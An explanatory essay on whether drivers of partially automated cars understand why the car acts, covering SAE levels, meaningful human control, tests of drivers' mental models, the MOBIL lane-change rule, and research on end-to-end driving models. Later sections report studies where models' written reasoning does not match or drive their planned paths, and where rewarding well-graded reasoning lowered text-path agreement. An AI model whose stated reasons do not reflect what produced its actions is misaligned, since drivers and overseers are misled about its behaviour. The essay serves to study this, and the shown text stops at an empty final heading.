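# How well drivers of partially automated cars understand the car's reasons for its actions

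## What the driver has to understand, and how it could be tested

A partially automated car controls both its steering and its speed while a human driver supervises and stays responsible for what happens. The car keeps to its lane and holds a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some systems also change lanes or take an exit without the driver steering. These systems make mistakes, sometimes without warning, and the driver then has to take over by steering, braking, accelerating or switching the system off.

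To do that in time, a driver needs some idea of why the car does what it does. A car that drifts left may be passing a slow truck, or its camera may have lost the lane markings. The driver should grab the wheel only in the second case. Researchers have studied drivers of partially automated cars with interviews, knowledge tests, simulators and crash records. Much of that work measures something related to understanding, such as whether the driver felt safe, rather than understanding itself, so it helps to define first what a driver would have to know and what would count as evidence of knowing it.

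### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineers' standards body, and runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) quote the definitions in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*. At Level 1, the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, which is partial automation, it handles both, but the driver is still responsible for what the standard calls object and event detection and response, which means noticing hazards such as a cone, a child or a swerving van and responding to them. A Level 3 car does all of the driving under set conditions, but the person must take the wheel when the car sends a request. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within its set conditions, and a Level 5 car wouldn't need one anywhere.

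Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, note that the person in the driver's seat still counts as driving up to Level 2 of the automation scale, but not from Level 3 up. Albergotti (2025), in *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level*, places Waymo's driverless taxis at Level 4, since they need nobody behind the wheel but keep to areas that the company has mapped in detail. Little depends on whether a passenger in one of these taxis understands why it changed lanes, but a driver in a Level 2 car needs to understand because they have to catch the car's errors.

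Three of the best-known Level 2 systems in the United States in 2026 are Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. They differ in whether the driver or the car starts a lane change.

According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the car decides for itself when to change lanes, picks forks to follow the route, steers around other vehicles and objects, and makes turns almost anywhere, always under the driver's supervision. Jacobs's *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has* reports that Tesla has dropped the simpler Autopilot package in the United States and Canada, so Full Self-Driving is now the only way to get automated steering in a new Tesla there.

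Super Cruise works hands-free on more than 600,000 miles of road that GM has mapped. GMC's guide *How to Use Super Cruise* lists four reasons the car will change lanes unprompted: to pass a slower vehicle, to leave a lane that is ending, to make room for traffic merging from a ramp, and to follow a route the driver has entered in Google Maps. The driver can also request a lane change with the turn signal. Drivers must still watch the road, but GM plans a version for 2028 that lets them look away, according to the Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026).

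In BlueCruise, whether the driver or the car initiates a lane change depends on the software version. Ford explained in a notice to owners that in version 1.4 the driver requests a lane change with the turn signal, and the car makes it when the path is clear. Version 1.5, which Ford announced in October 2024 and introduced on the 2025 Mustang Mach-E, starts the change itself after a visual and audible prompt. In Ford's own tests, it automated up to 45% of lane changes on an average drive. Version 1.5 does not seem to have spread far. In December 2026, Dnistran wrote in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's new vehicles have version 1.4, and that the typical BlueCruise driver uses it in an F-150 pickup. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes is also bringing a Level 2 system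 that overtakes by itself to the United States, starting with some Californian customers in December 2026.

When the car changes lanes without being asked, the driver has to work out why, whereas a driver who requested the change with the turn signal already knows.

Carmakers already treat some of this knowledge as the driver's duty. The car-review site Edmunds quoted Tesla's manual in 2026: "It is your responsibility to familiarize yourself with the limitations" of the system. Partial automation may not reduce what the driver has to know. Heikoop and colleagues tried to count what a newly licensed European driver must be able to do at each SAE level, using driving-test requirements, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and advanced driving courses. They distinguished skills, which people perform without thinking, from rules, which people recall and follow, and from knowledge-based behaviours,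 which require reasoning out a response to an unfamiliar situation. Between Level 0 and Level 2, the skills fall from 128 to 114 and the rules from 254 to 250, while the knowledge-based behaviours rise from 65 to 81. These counts are rough, because the researchers relied on inference where the literature ran out and counted checking the oil as a skill, just like steering. But the direction of the change is plausible, since the car takes over routine work and leaves the driver with the cases that need thought.

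### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons suggests one answer to how much of this the driver has to understand, and why it should be the driver rather than, say, the engineers. Campaigners and diplomats had demanded that such weapons stay under "meaningful human control" without settling what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave an account of such control and suggested that it would also fit self-driving cars. They were worried about responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Putting a human somewhere in the process does not close the gap, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on controls very little.

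Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds people responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and was sensitive to reasons, meaning that a strong enough reason against acting would have stopped them. A phobia can make a person unresponsive to reasons, while a brainwashed person still responds to reasons, but to somebody else's rather than their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the "process" include machines, and derive two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

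The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The reasons need not be the driver's. For example, a car that stops at red lights is responding to legislators' reasons.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

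Tracking stays abstract until someone specifies which reasons a car should respond to. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, where the theory took shape, borrowed a scheme published by the psychologist John Michon in 1985, which divides driving into a strategic level (where to go and by what route), a tactical level (manoeuvres such as overtaking) and an operational level (steering, braking and accelerating). Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, list moral reasons, such as respect for traffic regulations, alongside these three. Santoni de Sio and colleagues place reasons on a scale of proximity to the car's movement. An intention to steer left is very close, a plan to get home is further away, and a traffic law is further still. The distant reasons work through the near ones, as when a driver carries out a plan to get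 home through a long series of turns and speed changes.

Suppose a driver is heading home with Super Cruise engaged. She has set the speed to 65 miles an hour, the truck in front is doing 55, and her exit is a mile and a half ahead. The car signals, moves into the left lane and starts to pass. At the operational level she wants the car to steer smoothly, and it does. At the tactical level she wants to get past the truck, and the car is doing that. At the strategic level she wants to get home, but she may miss her exit if the car is still alongside the truck when it gets there. The same manoeuvre can therefore satisfy one of her reasons and defeat another, and designers have to decide which takes priority. A 2024 edition of Tesla's manual, for instance, described a setting for fewer lane changes that still let the car change lanes to follow the route, which put the driver's plan for the trip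 ahead of her preference about manoeuvres.

### The two directions

So far the question has been whether the car's behaviour responds to the driver's reasons. Driver understanding concerns whether the driver can correctly say why the car acted and what it will do next. The car's reason for an action is the feature of the situation that the software registered and that led to the action, together with the goal the action served. Calling this a reason does not imply that the car has a mind.

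The same lane change can go wrong in either direction at each of Michon's levels.

| Level | What the driver wants | The car fails to follow the driver if | The driver fails to follow the car if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | To take the next exit | it is still in the left lane at the exit | she thinks it is following her route when it is only passing the truck |
| Tactical | To pass the truck | it stays behind the truck | she thinks it is passing the truck when it is leaving a lane that ends |
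| Operational | Smooth, steady steering | it jerks towards the lane line | she takes a wobble for the start of a lane change when the camera has lost the markings |

In the tactical row, the driver can be wrong about the car's reason and still be content. All four of GM's purposes for an automatic lane change can produce a move to the left that looks the same from the driver's seat. Suppose the car moves left because the lane is ending, but the driver believes it pulled out to pass a truck. She wanted to pass the truck and does, so she is satisfied, but she comes away with a false idea of how early the car pulls out for slow traffic. A driver may also know that the car is passing a slower vehicle and be annoyed because her exit is coming up. Whether the car did what the driver wanted is therefore a poor guide to whether she knew what it was doing. When Suryana and colleagues applied the tracking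 condition to interviews with Tesla drivers, they coded only whether the car did what the driver wanted.

Still, the tracing condition connects the two directions, because it requires a human who understands the system. One objection is that this human need not be the driver. Any one person who understands the system satisfies the condition, and an engineer at GM surely understands Super Cruise better than any customer will.

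The person responsible for a system also has to understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it, so there is a responsibility gap. The case closely fits partial automation, with a carmaker in place of the programmers and a driver in place of the commanders. Tesla, GM and Ford all tell the driver to supervise and be ready to take over. Because they make the driver responsible, they need the driver to understand the system. They also share responsibility for providing that understanding. On the same account, users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that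 check impossible or unduly hard.

The tracing condition does not settle how detailed the driver's understanding must be. It concerns what the system can do in general, and a driver could know that Super Cruise will not steer around a traffic cone without knowing why it moved left a moment ago. Heikoop and colleagues set a stricter standard, asking for someone who can "fully understand" the system's real capabilities, which few drivers and perhaps not all engineers could do. For supervision, the sensible standard lies between these. The driver needs to know enough to recognise when the car's next action is likely to be wrong. Single actions matter because drivers learn about the system mostly from them. A driver who repeatedly misreads the car's reasons will form a wrong general picture of how it behaves.

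Psychologists call such a picture a mental model, meaning a person's working idea of what a system does, when and why. Philosophers and engineers later turned meaningful human control into design properties, and the driver's mental model is one half of a property they called shared representations. The person and the software each need a representation of the task, of who is doing which part of it, and of the other's abilities and limits, and the two representations have to be compatible. The software must therefore allow for the driver's slow reactions and wandering attention, while the driver must allow for what the sensors miss. In a typical breakdown, the driver believes that the car has control when the software has already handed it back. On this view, shared representations are necessary for meaningful human control but do not guarantee it.

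### Three tests of accurate understanding

If a mental model is a picture of what the car does, when and why, a researcher can check it against the car. The researcher could ask the driver three kinds of question, which differ in how easily a driver with a bad model can answer them correctly.

**Predicting the next action.** The researcher stops a simulator or a video and asks the driver what the car will do in the next ten seconds. Of the three, this is closest to the driver's real job, since a takeover that begins after the car has made a mistake may come too late. But a driver can score well without understanding the car. If the car stays in its lane in 95 of every 100 ten-second stretches, a driver who always predicts that it will do so scores 95%. A fair test therefore has to oversample the moments when something is about to change, and compare the driver's score with that of someone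 who always guesses the most common outcome.

To mark the driver's answer, a tester needs a record of what the software registered as well as what the car did, because the outcome alone doesn't show why a prediction failed. Suppose the driver predicts that the car will pass the truck, and it doesn't. She may be wrong about when the system overtakes. Or she may be right about that, but the radar has detected a motorcycle in the blind spot that she couldn't see. GMC explains that Super Cruise will not change lanes when its blind-zone system detects a vehicle.

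**Explaining the last action.** The researcher waits until the car has moved, then asks the driver why it did so. Checking the answer requires a record of what led to the manoeuvre. The view through the windscreen is again not enough, since a slow truck and an ending lane may both have been visible. The car's display may not show the reason either. GM's Driving Visualizer shows the lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians that the forward camera has detected, and the path the car is about to take, but it doesn't single out which of them led to the manoeuvre.

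BlueCruise 1.5 also shows a reason on the screen, such as slower traffic or moving out of the passing lane, but a driver can repeat the message without understanding it. The message may also be less specific than the condition that triggered the lane change. Ford's *What They're Saying* (2025) describes the car as changing lanes when another vehicle is following too closely in the passing lane. A driver who answers "because we were in the passing lane" is partly right. Whoever marks the test has to decide beforehand whether to count that answer as correct. They also have to specify which of Michon's levels the answer should be at, since "to get past the truck" and "to get home" can both be true of the same lane change.

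**Saying what the car would have done had one thing been different.** This test is the hardest to pass by accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea behind it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if their belief follows the fact. On Nozick's account, S knows that P when four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe it.
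4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The third and fourth conditions concern situations that have not occurred, and they exclude beliefs that are right for the wrong reason. The two philosophers give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but was found to have relied on the background, because the wolves in its training pictures mostly stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

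A driver can also predict the car's actions correctly for the wrong reason. He might believe, for example, that Super Cruise changes lanes whenever something is blocking its lane. Behind slow trucks, he would predict the lane change correctly and afterwards give the sensible explanation that something was in the way, so he could pass both of the easier tests for months. If he were then asked what the car would have done had the obstacle been a construction barrier, he would say that it would have changed lanes. According to GMC, Super Cruise cannot steer to avoid objects, including barriers, cones and debris. Asking him this reveals the false belief most likely to hurt him, without putting anyone at risk.

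A log of a real drive is not enough to mark a driver's answer to a "what if" question, because it records what the software registered and what the car then did, but not what the car would have done in a different scene. A researcher has to run the recorded scene through the software again with one thing changed, or collect many logged scenes that differ in little else. This is fairly simple in a simulator, because the experimenter has chosen the rules the automation follows. It is harder with a car on sale, and harder still when a trained network controls the car, because even its engineers may struggle to say which feature of the scene affected the car's action.

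### Ratings of safety, trust and understanding

Questionnaires are far cheaper and need no data from the car. Three ratings are common in this field. Perceived safety is how safe the driver feels, rather than the actual risk of a crash. Trust is the driver's willingness to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain. Felt understanding is how well the driver thinks they understand the system.

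The driver who expects his car to steer around a barrier may score high on all three measures, because he feels safe, relies on the car and believes he understands it. Another driver, who has read the guide and knows that the car will stay in its lane, may feel less safe in roadworks and trust the system less there. She may even rate her own understanding lower, because she has learned how much she had been assuming. Across a group of such drivers, accuracy and felt understanding could be negatively correlated, and a study that measured both could test whether they are.

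The ratings are useful for other purposes. Suryana and colleagues cite repeated findings that perceived safety and trust influence whether people will adopt automated driving, and a driver who trusts the car too much is likely to look up from her phone too late, however well she could explain its behavior. But a driver can give a high rating on any of these measures and still have a mental model that is wrong about what the car will do at the next barrier.

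## What counts as a car's reason

When a researcher asks a driver why the car moved left behind a slow truck, several answers are right, because the question can mean different things.

### Purpose, cause and justification

Someone who asks why the car moved into the left lane may want to know the purpose of the move, which was to get past a truck. They may want to know its cause in the software. The sensors detected a vehicle ahead traveling at 55 miles an hour, and the planning software compared the two lanes and rated the left one higher. Or they may want to know what justified the move, such as a clear left lane, a road where passing is legal and a driver who wanted to keep her speed.

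A car's reason for an action is the cause and the purpose together. Whether the action is justified is a separate question, because a car can brake for a reason and still be wrong to brake. If the driver's exit is close, a lane change has the same cause and purpose as it would elsewhere, but it is less justified because she may miss the exit. A driver deciding whether to take over has to judge whether the car's action is justified, and she can rarely do that without some idea of what the car is doing and what triggered it.

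### Whether a car has reasons of its own

Philosophers disagree about whether a car can literally have purposes. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people work from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act accordingly. A good player can often predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, whereas nobody can do so by tracing its circuits. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really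 does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact about an inner mind to discover.

On this view, a driver is justified in thinking "it wants to get past that truck and it has seen the gap" as long as the thought predicts the car's behavior well. By the same test, she shouldn't credit Super Cruise with wanting to avoid collisions, because she would then expect it to steer around a traffic cone, which it cannot do. The design stance predicts better here, because GM built the system to follow a lane and keep its distance. A driver supervises the car because of cases like this, so she needs to know when to stop thinking of it as a sensible agent.

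In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even a machine that always did what good reasons recommend would not be acting for those reasons. On one common account, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire that together produce the action. On another, it requires the ability to treat a fact as counting in favour of the action. They think machines have neither. Their subject was autonomous weapons, but a similar argument applies to cars. By that argument, the slow truck is only an input to the software, and the reasons for passing it belong to the engineers who decided that the car should pass slow trucks.

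In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that an automated car has limited agency because it pursues goals based on a representation of the road. But people set those goals and can stop the car, so he describes the arrangement as a collaboration in which humans are in charge and responsible. In a Level 2 car, the driver supervises the collaboration.

This dispute matters more for blame than for driver understanding. A driver can be right or wrong that the car moved left because of the truck, whether or not the truck was "the car's own" reason. But the sceptics' point that engineers fixed the car's purposes in advance, for situations they had thought of or collected data on, is still useful to drivers. When the car does something odd, a driver may learn more by asking what its makers built it to do than by asking what the car itself is trying to do.

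### The explanations people prefer

Most people take the intentional stance towards cars without being taught to. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people in the United States to explain what a blue car did in short animated traffic scenes, shown from above. Each person saw seven of the 14 scenes. In one, the blue car turned a corner and stopped for pedestrians who had been hidden behind a building. For each scene, participants described what the car did, explained why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, explained how the scene influenced it, and described changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. The researchers told half of the participants that the blue car was a "self-driving car" and the other half only that it was a "car".

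A second group of 382 people rated the answers, except the plain descriptions. Each rater saw one scene and 13 explanations of it, and scored how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, how much it concerned the car's goals or intentions, and whether it helped them judge when to trust the car. Answers about purposes and those about influences both scored slightly higher for quality than answers about how things could have gone differently. The best predictor of a high score was how much the raters thought the explanation referred to the car's goals. Whether the writer had been thinking of a self-driving car or an ordinary one made no detectable difference. Even when writers were asked only to describe the car's actions, 38% of their answers used wording that implied a purpose, such as "waited for pedestrians to cross".

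The experiment shows which explanations of a car's actions people prefer, but these may not be accurate. One explanation of the pedestrian scene, that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians", scored 4.8 out of 5. The raters had no record of any driving software to check this against. They also preferred longer explanations, though length does not indicate accuracy. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and leave open whether explanations in terms of purpose help anyone predict what a car will do.

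There is some reason to doubt that the explanations people rate highest help them most. In earlier studies of simpler systems, which Gyevnar and colleagues review, people predicted a system's decisions better after reading how a different input would have changed the result. Users of one such system, which judged whether somebody had drunk too much to drive, also found these explanations more satisfying. In the driving experiment, the same kind of explanation scored lowest. That may be partly because people were asked to change the scene rather than to explain the car. But a carmaker that chose its on-screen messages by customer ratings might drop the ones drivers learn most from.

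### A lane change with readable rules

The software determines how much there is for a driver to understand. When engineers write the decision rules by hand, they can look up the cause of a lane change. A well-known example is MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), which Arne Kesting, Martin Treiber and Dirk Helbing introduced in 2007. Researchers use it mainly to simulate traffic, although *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing* (2023) also proposes it for automated lane changes on motorways.

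MOBIL relies on a separate car-following model, which predicts how hard each vehicle will accelerate or brake given the traffic ahead of it. It compares these predictions for staying in the lane and for leaving it, and allows the change only if two conditions hold. The first, as *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets it out, concerns safety:

ã_n > b_safe

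Here ã_n is the acceleration of the new follower, the vehicle that would end up behind the car in the new lane. The tilde means "after the lane change". The limit b_safe is the hardest braking the car may impose on that vehicle, written as a negative acceleration.

The second condition asks whether the change is worth making. *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) gives it as:

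(ã_c − a_c) + p × [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa_th

The first bracket is the car's own gain in acceleration. The other two are the gains or losses for the new follower and for the old follower, which is the vehicle now behind the car. The politeness factor p sets how much the followers count. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) describes the car as considerate when p is positive, selfish when it is zero and aggressive when it is negative. The threshold Δa_th stops the car from changing lanes for a trivial gain.

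Suppose the driver has set her speed to 65 miles an hour and is coming up behind a truck doing 55. The following numbers are made up, and the rule is not any carmaker's code. Accelerations are in metres per second squared, b_safe is −3, p is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2. Her car must brake at 0.6 if it stays in its lane but can accelerate at 0.3 if it moves left, a gain of 0.9. The car behind her is braking at 0.5 and would need to brake at only 0.3 once she has gone, a gain of 0.2. A van in the left lane is holding a steady speed and would have to brake if she moved over, by an amount that depends on how close it is.

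| Situation | Van's acceleration after the change | Safety condition | Incentive total | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van well back | −0.8 | met | 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6 | changes lane |
| Van closer | −2.4 | met | 0.9 + 0.5 × (−2.4 + 0.2) = −0.2 | stays |
| Van very close | −3.5 | not met | irrelevant | stays |
| No van or car behind, truck doing 63 | none | met | 0.1 | stays |

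In three of these situations the driver sees her car stay behind a truck, but the car's reason is different each time. When the van is very close, changing lanes would be unsafe. When the van is a little further back, changing lanes would meet the safety condition but hinder the van too much for what her car would gain. When the truck is doing 63, her car would gain too little from changing lanes. The driver might say "it wasn't safe to pull out" in all three cases, but she would be right only in the first.

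Rules like these also let a tester mark answers to "what if" questions exactly. With these settings and the truck doing 55, the car will not pull out if the van would have to brake at 1.6 or more. If p were zero, the car would pull out in front of the closer van, because its own gain of 0.9 exceeds the threshold and the van's braking stays within the safety limit. Drivers won't do this arithmetic on the road, but they could learn that the car generally holds back for traffic in the next lane well before pulling out becomes dangerous.

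The formula also shows the purposes. Its terms reward the car for keeping up speed and for not making other vehicles brake. It has no term for the driver's exit, so unless the engineers add one, the car might begin to pass the truck just before she needs to leave the road. They can also add terms for other people's reasons. For example, some versions of MOBIL include a bias towards one lane, which can represent a law requiring drivers to keep right.

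The numbers in the formula also need explaining, and the explanation is how engineers chose them. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a politeness factor of 1 for vehicles to the side and 0.5 for those behind. The researchers chose these values by rules of thumb because the algorithm performed best with them. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses standard values from the literature, since lane changes were too rare in its highway recordings to support reliable estimates. This fits the view that the reasons belong to the designers. If the car waits for a van that a human driver would have pulled out in front of, a full explanation has to include the designers' choice of 0.5.

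### Software with no such rule

End-to-end driving software is a trained network that turns camera or other sensor input into a driving path without separate hand-written decision rules, so it has no politeness factor to look up. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a model of this kind, describes the industry as increasingly moving towards the approach. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds, as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values. Versions of the model have between half a billion and seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Nvidia used 80,000 hours of recorded driving.

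A network trained on recordings of human driving may well leave room for vans, because the drivers in the recordings did. But no line of code specifies how much room to leave or what the car gains by leaving it. An engineer can rerun a recorded scene with the van removed, and if the path changes, the van mattered in that scene. This does not reveal a rule, and the van may have no effect in a scene with different light or a different road. The network's purpose is also less definite. Much of the training rewards the network for producing a path close to the one a human drove, so "to get past the truck" may describe the human's purpose better than anything in the network.

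Several developers have responded by training driving models to write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo writes a single sentence that links a decision to its cause, for example that it will nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. Nvidia calls this a "chain of causation" and trained the model on 700,000 video clips labelled this way. Human annotators labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. The annotators first watched the two seconds before a decision and marked whatever might have influenced it. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking it to what they had marked.

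The labellers could not cite anything that happened after the decision, and they had to prefer an immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, to a background one, such as a red light further on. But they were still inferring from video why someone else had acted, much as participants did in the blue car experiment. A model trained on their sentences learns to write what an observer would consider a good reason.

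One of Nvidia's results shows that written reasons can improve while their connection to the driving gets worse. After the first round of training, a small version of the model scored 3.1 out of 5 when another AI model graded its reasoning against the reference labels. Its path matched what the text described in 62% of cases. Nvidia then trained it further, rewarding only well-graded reasoning. The grade rose to 4.5, but the match rate fell to 53%. When Nvidia also rewarded agreement between text and path, the grade stayed at 4.5 and the match rate rose to 85%.

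### Tests of whether the written reasoning steers the car

Even perfect agreement would not show that the model acted for the reason it wrote down. An explanation is faithful only if it matches what produced the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that some of them compute both the text and the path from the same visual information, without the path depending on the text. The text can then be a rationalisation that happens to fit. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) state the stricter requirement as an intervention on the model's reasoning. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the camera images must not be able to bypass the reasoning and keep the car in its lane.

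Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether a driving model's plans depend on its written reasoning. They trained models on about 50,000 scenes from real drives, giving only some of them written reasoning to learn from. On a test that scores a three-second path out of 100, the model with reasoning got 92.56 and the model without it got 92.58. A model with neither reasoning nor camera images got 92.92. The score fell to 54.56 without a short text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route. When the researchers replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. When they mirrored the car's recent sideways motion in the text input, the model would reason correctly from the images towards a left turn and then plan a right turn. They found this contradiction in every sample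 they tested.

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product. But in their test it could hardly have been anything else, because a car's speed and heading already largely determine where it will be in three seconds. They also studied mainly models they had trained themselves.

A later study from the Korean university KAIST is more direct, because it edits the reasoning of four models that other groups had released. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the reasoning text, kept the camera images the same and measured how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording can affect a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras to give a sense of scale.

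In Alpamayo-1.5, a newer version of Nvidia's model, rewriting the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, which is 19% of the 3.28 metres that blanking the cameras moved it. No other change of meaning had as large an effect on any of the models. Removing the text or replacing it with meaningless filler affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did. In ORION, an instruction to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. The written reason therefore has some influence in the best case, and training may strengthen it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changes of meaning than the tested version of Alpamayo-R1, and only the newer model had received reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good outputs.

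Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasoning described the path correctly. In scenes where the text committed to going left or right, they looked at whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5 matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about what chance would give. The Alpamayo figures need some caution because many of the stated moves are small nudges, and on a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart, and they should differ more than that if the stated direction meant much.

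The two measurements together show why agreement between text and path is weak evidence of faithfulness. AutoVLA nearly always went in the direction its text described, yet changing the meaning of the text had little effect on its path. The text and the path probably both followed from the driving instruction that the model receives as input. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to edits, but its text was a poor guide to its direction. A driver who read AutoVLA's sentences on a screen would find them accurate and conclude that she knew why the car was turning. She could use them to anticipate what the car was about to do, which is useful for supervision, but she could not rely on them to predict what it would do if the stated cause were absent.

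The link between a model's text and its path matters most with unusual hazards. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the hazard in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%. It did both, with the text correctly accounting for the path, in 4.6%. In one scene, its text said it would yield to a cyclist, but its path didn't slow down. A model the researchers had trained for consistency between images, text and path achieved 7.6%, a difference of about two scenes. None of the models had been trained on generated images, and the researchers treat the figures only as a sign of direction, so the low scores are weak evidence of how these models would handle a real fire. They do suggest that a car may not brake for a hazard even when its text about the hazard is sensible.

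These are research models, and the results may not apply to software on sale. But they affect how to test a driver's understanding of an end-to-end car. If the car displays a reason for an action, a tester cannot assume that reason is correct when grading the driver's answers.

### When the driver cannot see the reason

To a driver, the software matters less than whether the reason is visible on the road. Suppose she and the car have both detected a slow truck ahead. When the car signals and moves left, she can attribute the move to the truck and see that the left lane is clear. She may still be wrong, for instance if the car is moving because its lane ends, but she has the evidence she needs to find out.

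Suppose the car brakes hard on a quiet street because a ball has rolled out from behind a parked truck and a child is about to follow it, as in one of the scenes that Gyevnar and colleagues used. Their participants watched from above and could see the ball. A driver who was checking her mirror sees only an empty road. The car has a purpose, a cause and a good justification for braking, but she can't see any of them. If she decides that the system is faulty and presses the accelerator, she overrides the braking when the child is about to enter the road.

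The car may brake just as hard when its software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. This is called phantom braking, and at first it feels the same as braking for the child. The purpose is the same, and so is the form of the cause, since the software registered something in the car's path both times. But the braking isn't justified, because nothing is there. A driver who says "it detected an obstacle and braked to avoid it" has explained the car's action correctly in both cases. An on-screen message reading "braking for obstacle" would also be faithful in both, since it reports what the software registered.

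Understanding the car's reason therefore doesn't always tell the driver whether to take over. She also needs to know how often the system is wrong in similar places. If she knows it tends to brake under bridges in low sun, she can suspect a false detection there and take a sudden stop beside parked cars more seriously. A display that marks where the software detected the obstacle would help her more than a message that only names it, because she could check that spot.

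## Interviews with Tesla drivers

Between February and June 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology interviewed 103 drivers of partially automated Teslas. Many of these drivers' cars had braked on empty roads, changed lanes with nobody around or suddenly told them to take over, for reasons the drivers could not see. None of the 35 questions in the interview guide called for drivers to explain one of the car's actions, so the evidence about their understanding comes from remarks they made while talking about safety, trust and why they switch the system off.

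### The drivers and their software

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited drivers through social media, Tesla forums and owners' groups, and interviewed them over Zoom for 78 minutes on average. The drivers had a mean age of 43, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and Full Self-Driving Beta for eight. Tesla had chosen who could try the Beta, favouring people such as presidents of owners' clubs and drivers with a high safety score. These drivers probably understood their cars better than most Tesla owners did, and may have liked them more.

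Autopilot was meant for highways, and the Beta extended automated driving to city streets. Most of the drivers (82%) had both, and the rest had only Autopilot. In *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) analysed the trust ratings and found that 93% of the drivers trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it, whereas 42% trusted the Beta and 36% distrusted it.

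One driver mentioned version 10.2 of the Beta, which dates from late 2021. Tesla has since changed the software a great deal and renamed it Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced the hand-written rules for city streets with end-to-end driving software. A driver's theory about what set off phantom braking in 2022 may therefore be wrong for a new Tesla, though the way people form such theories has probably changed less. Newer interviews are scarce. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who had used Full Self-Driving for at least six months, some of whom the researchers found through X.

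### Counting moments of safety and trust

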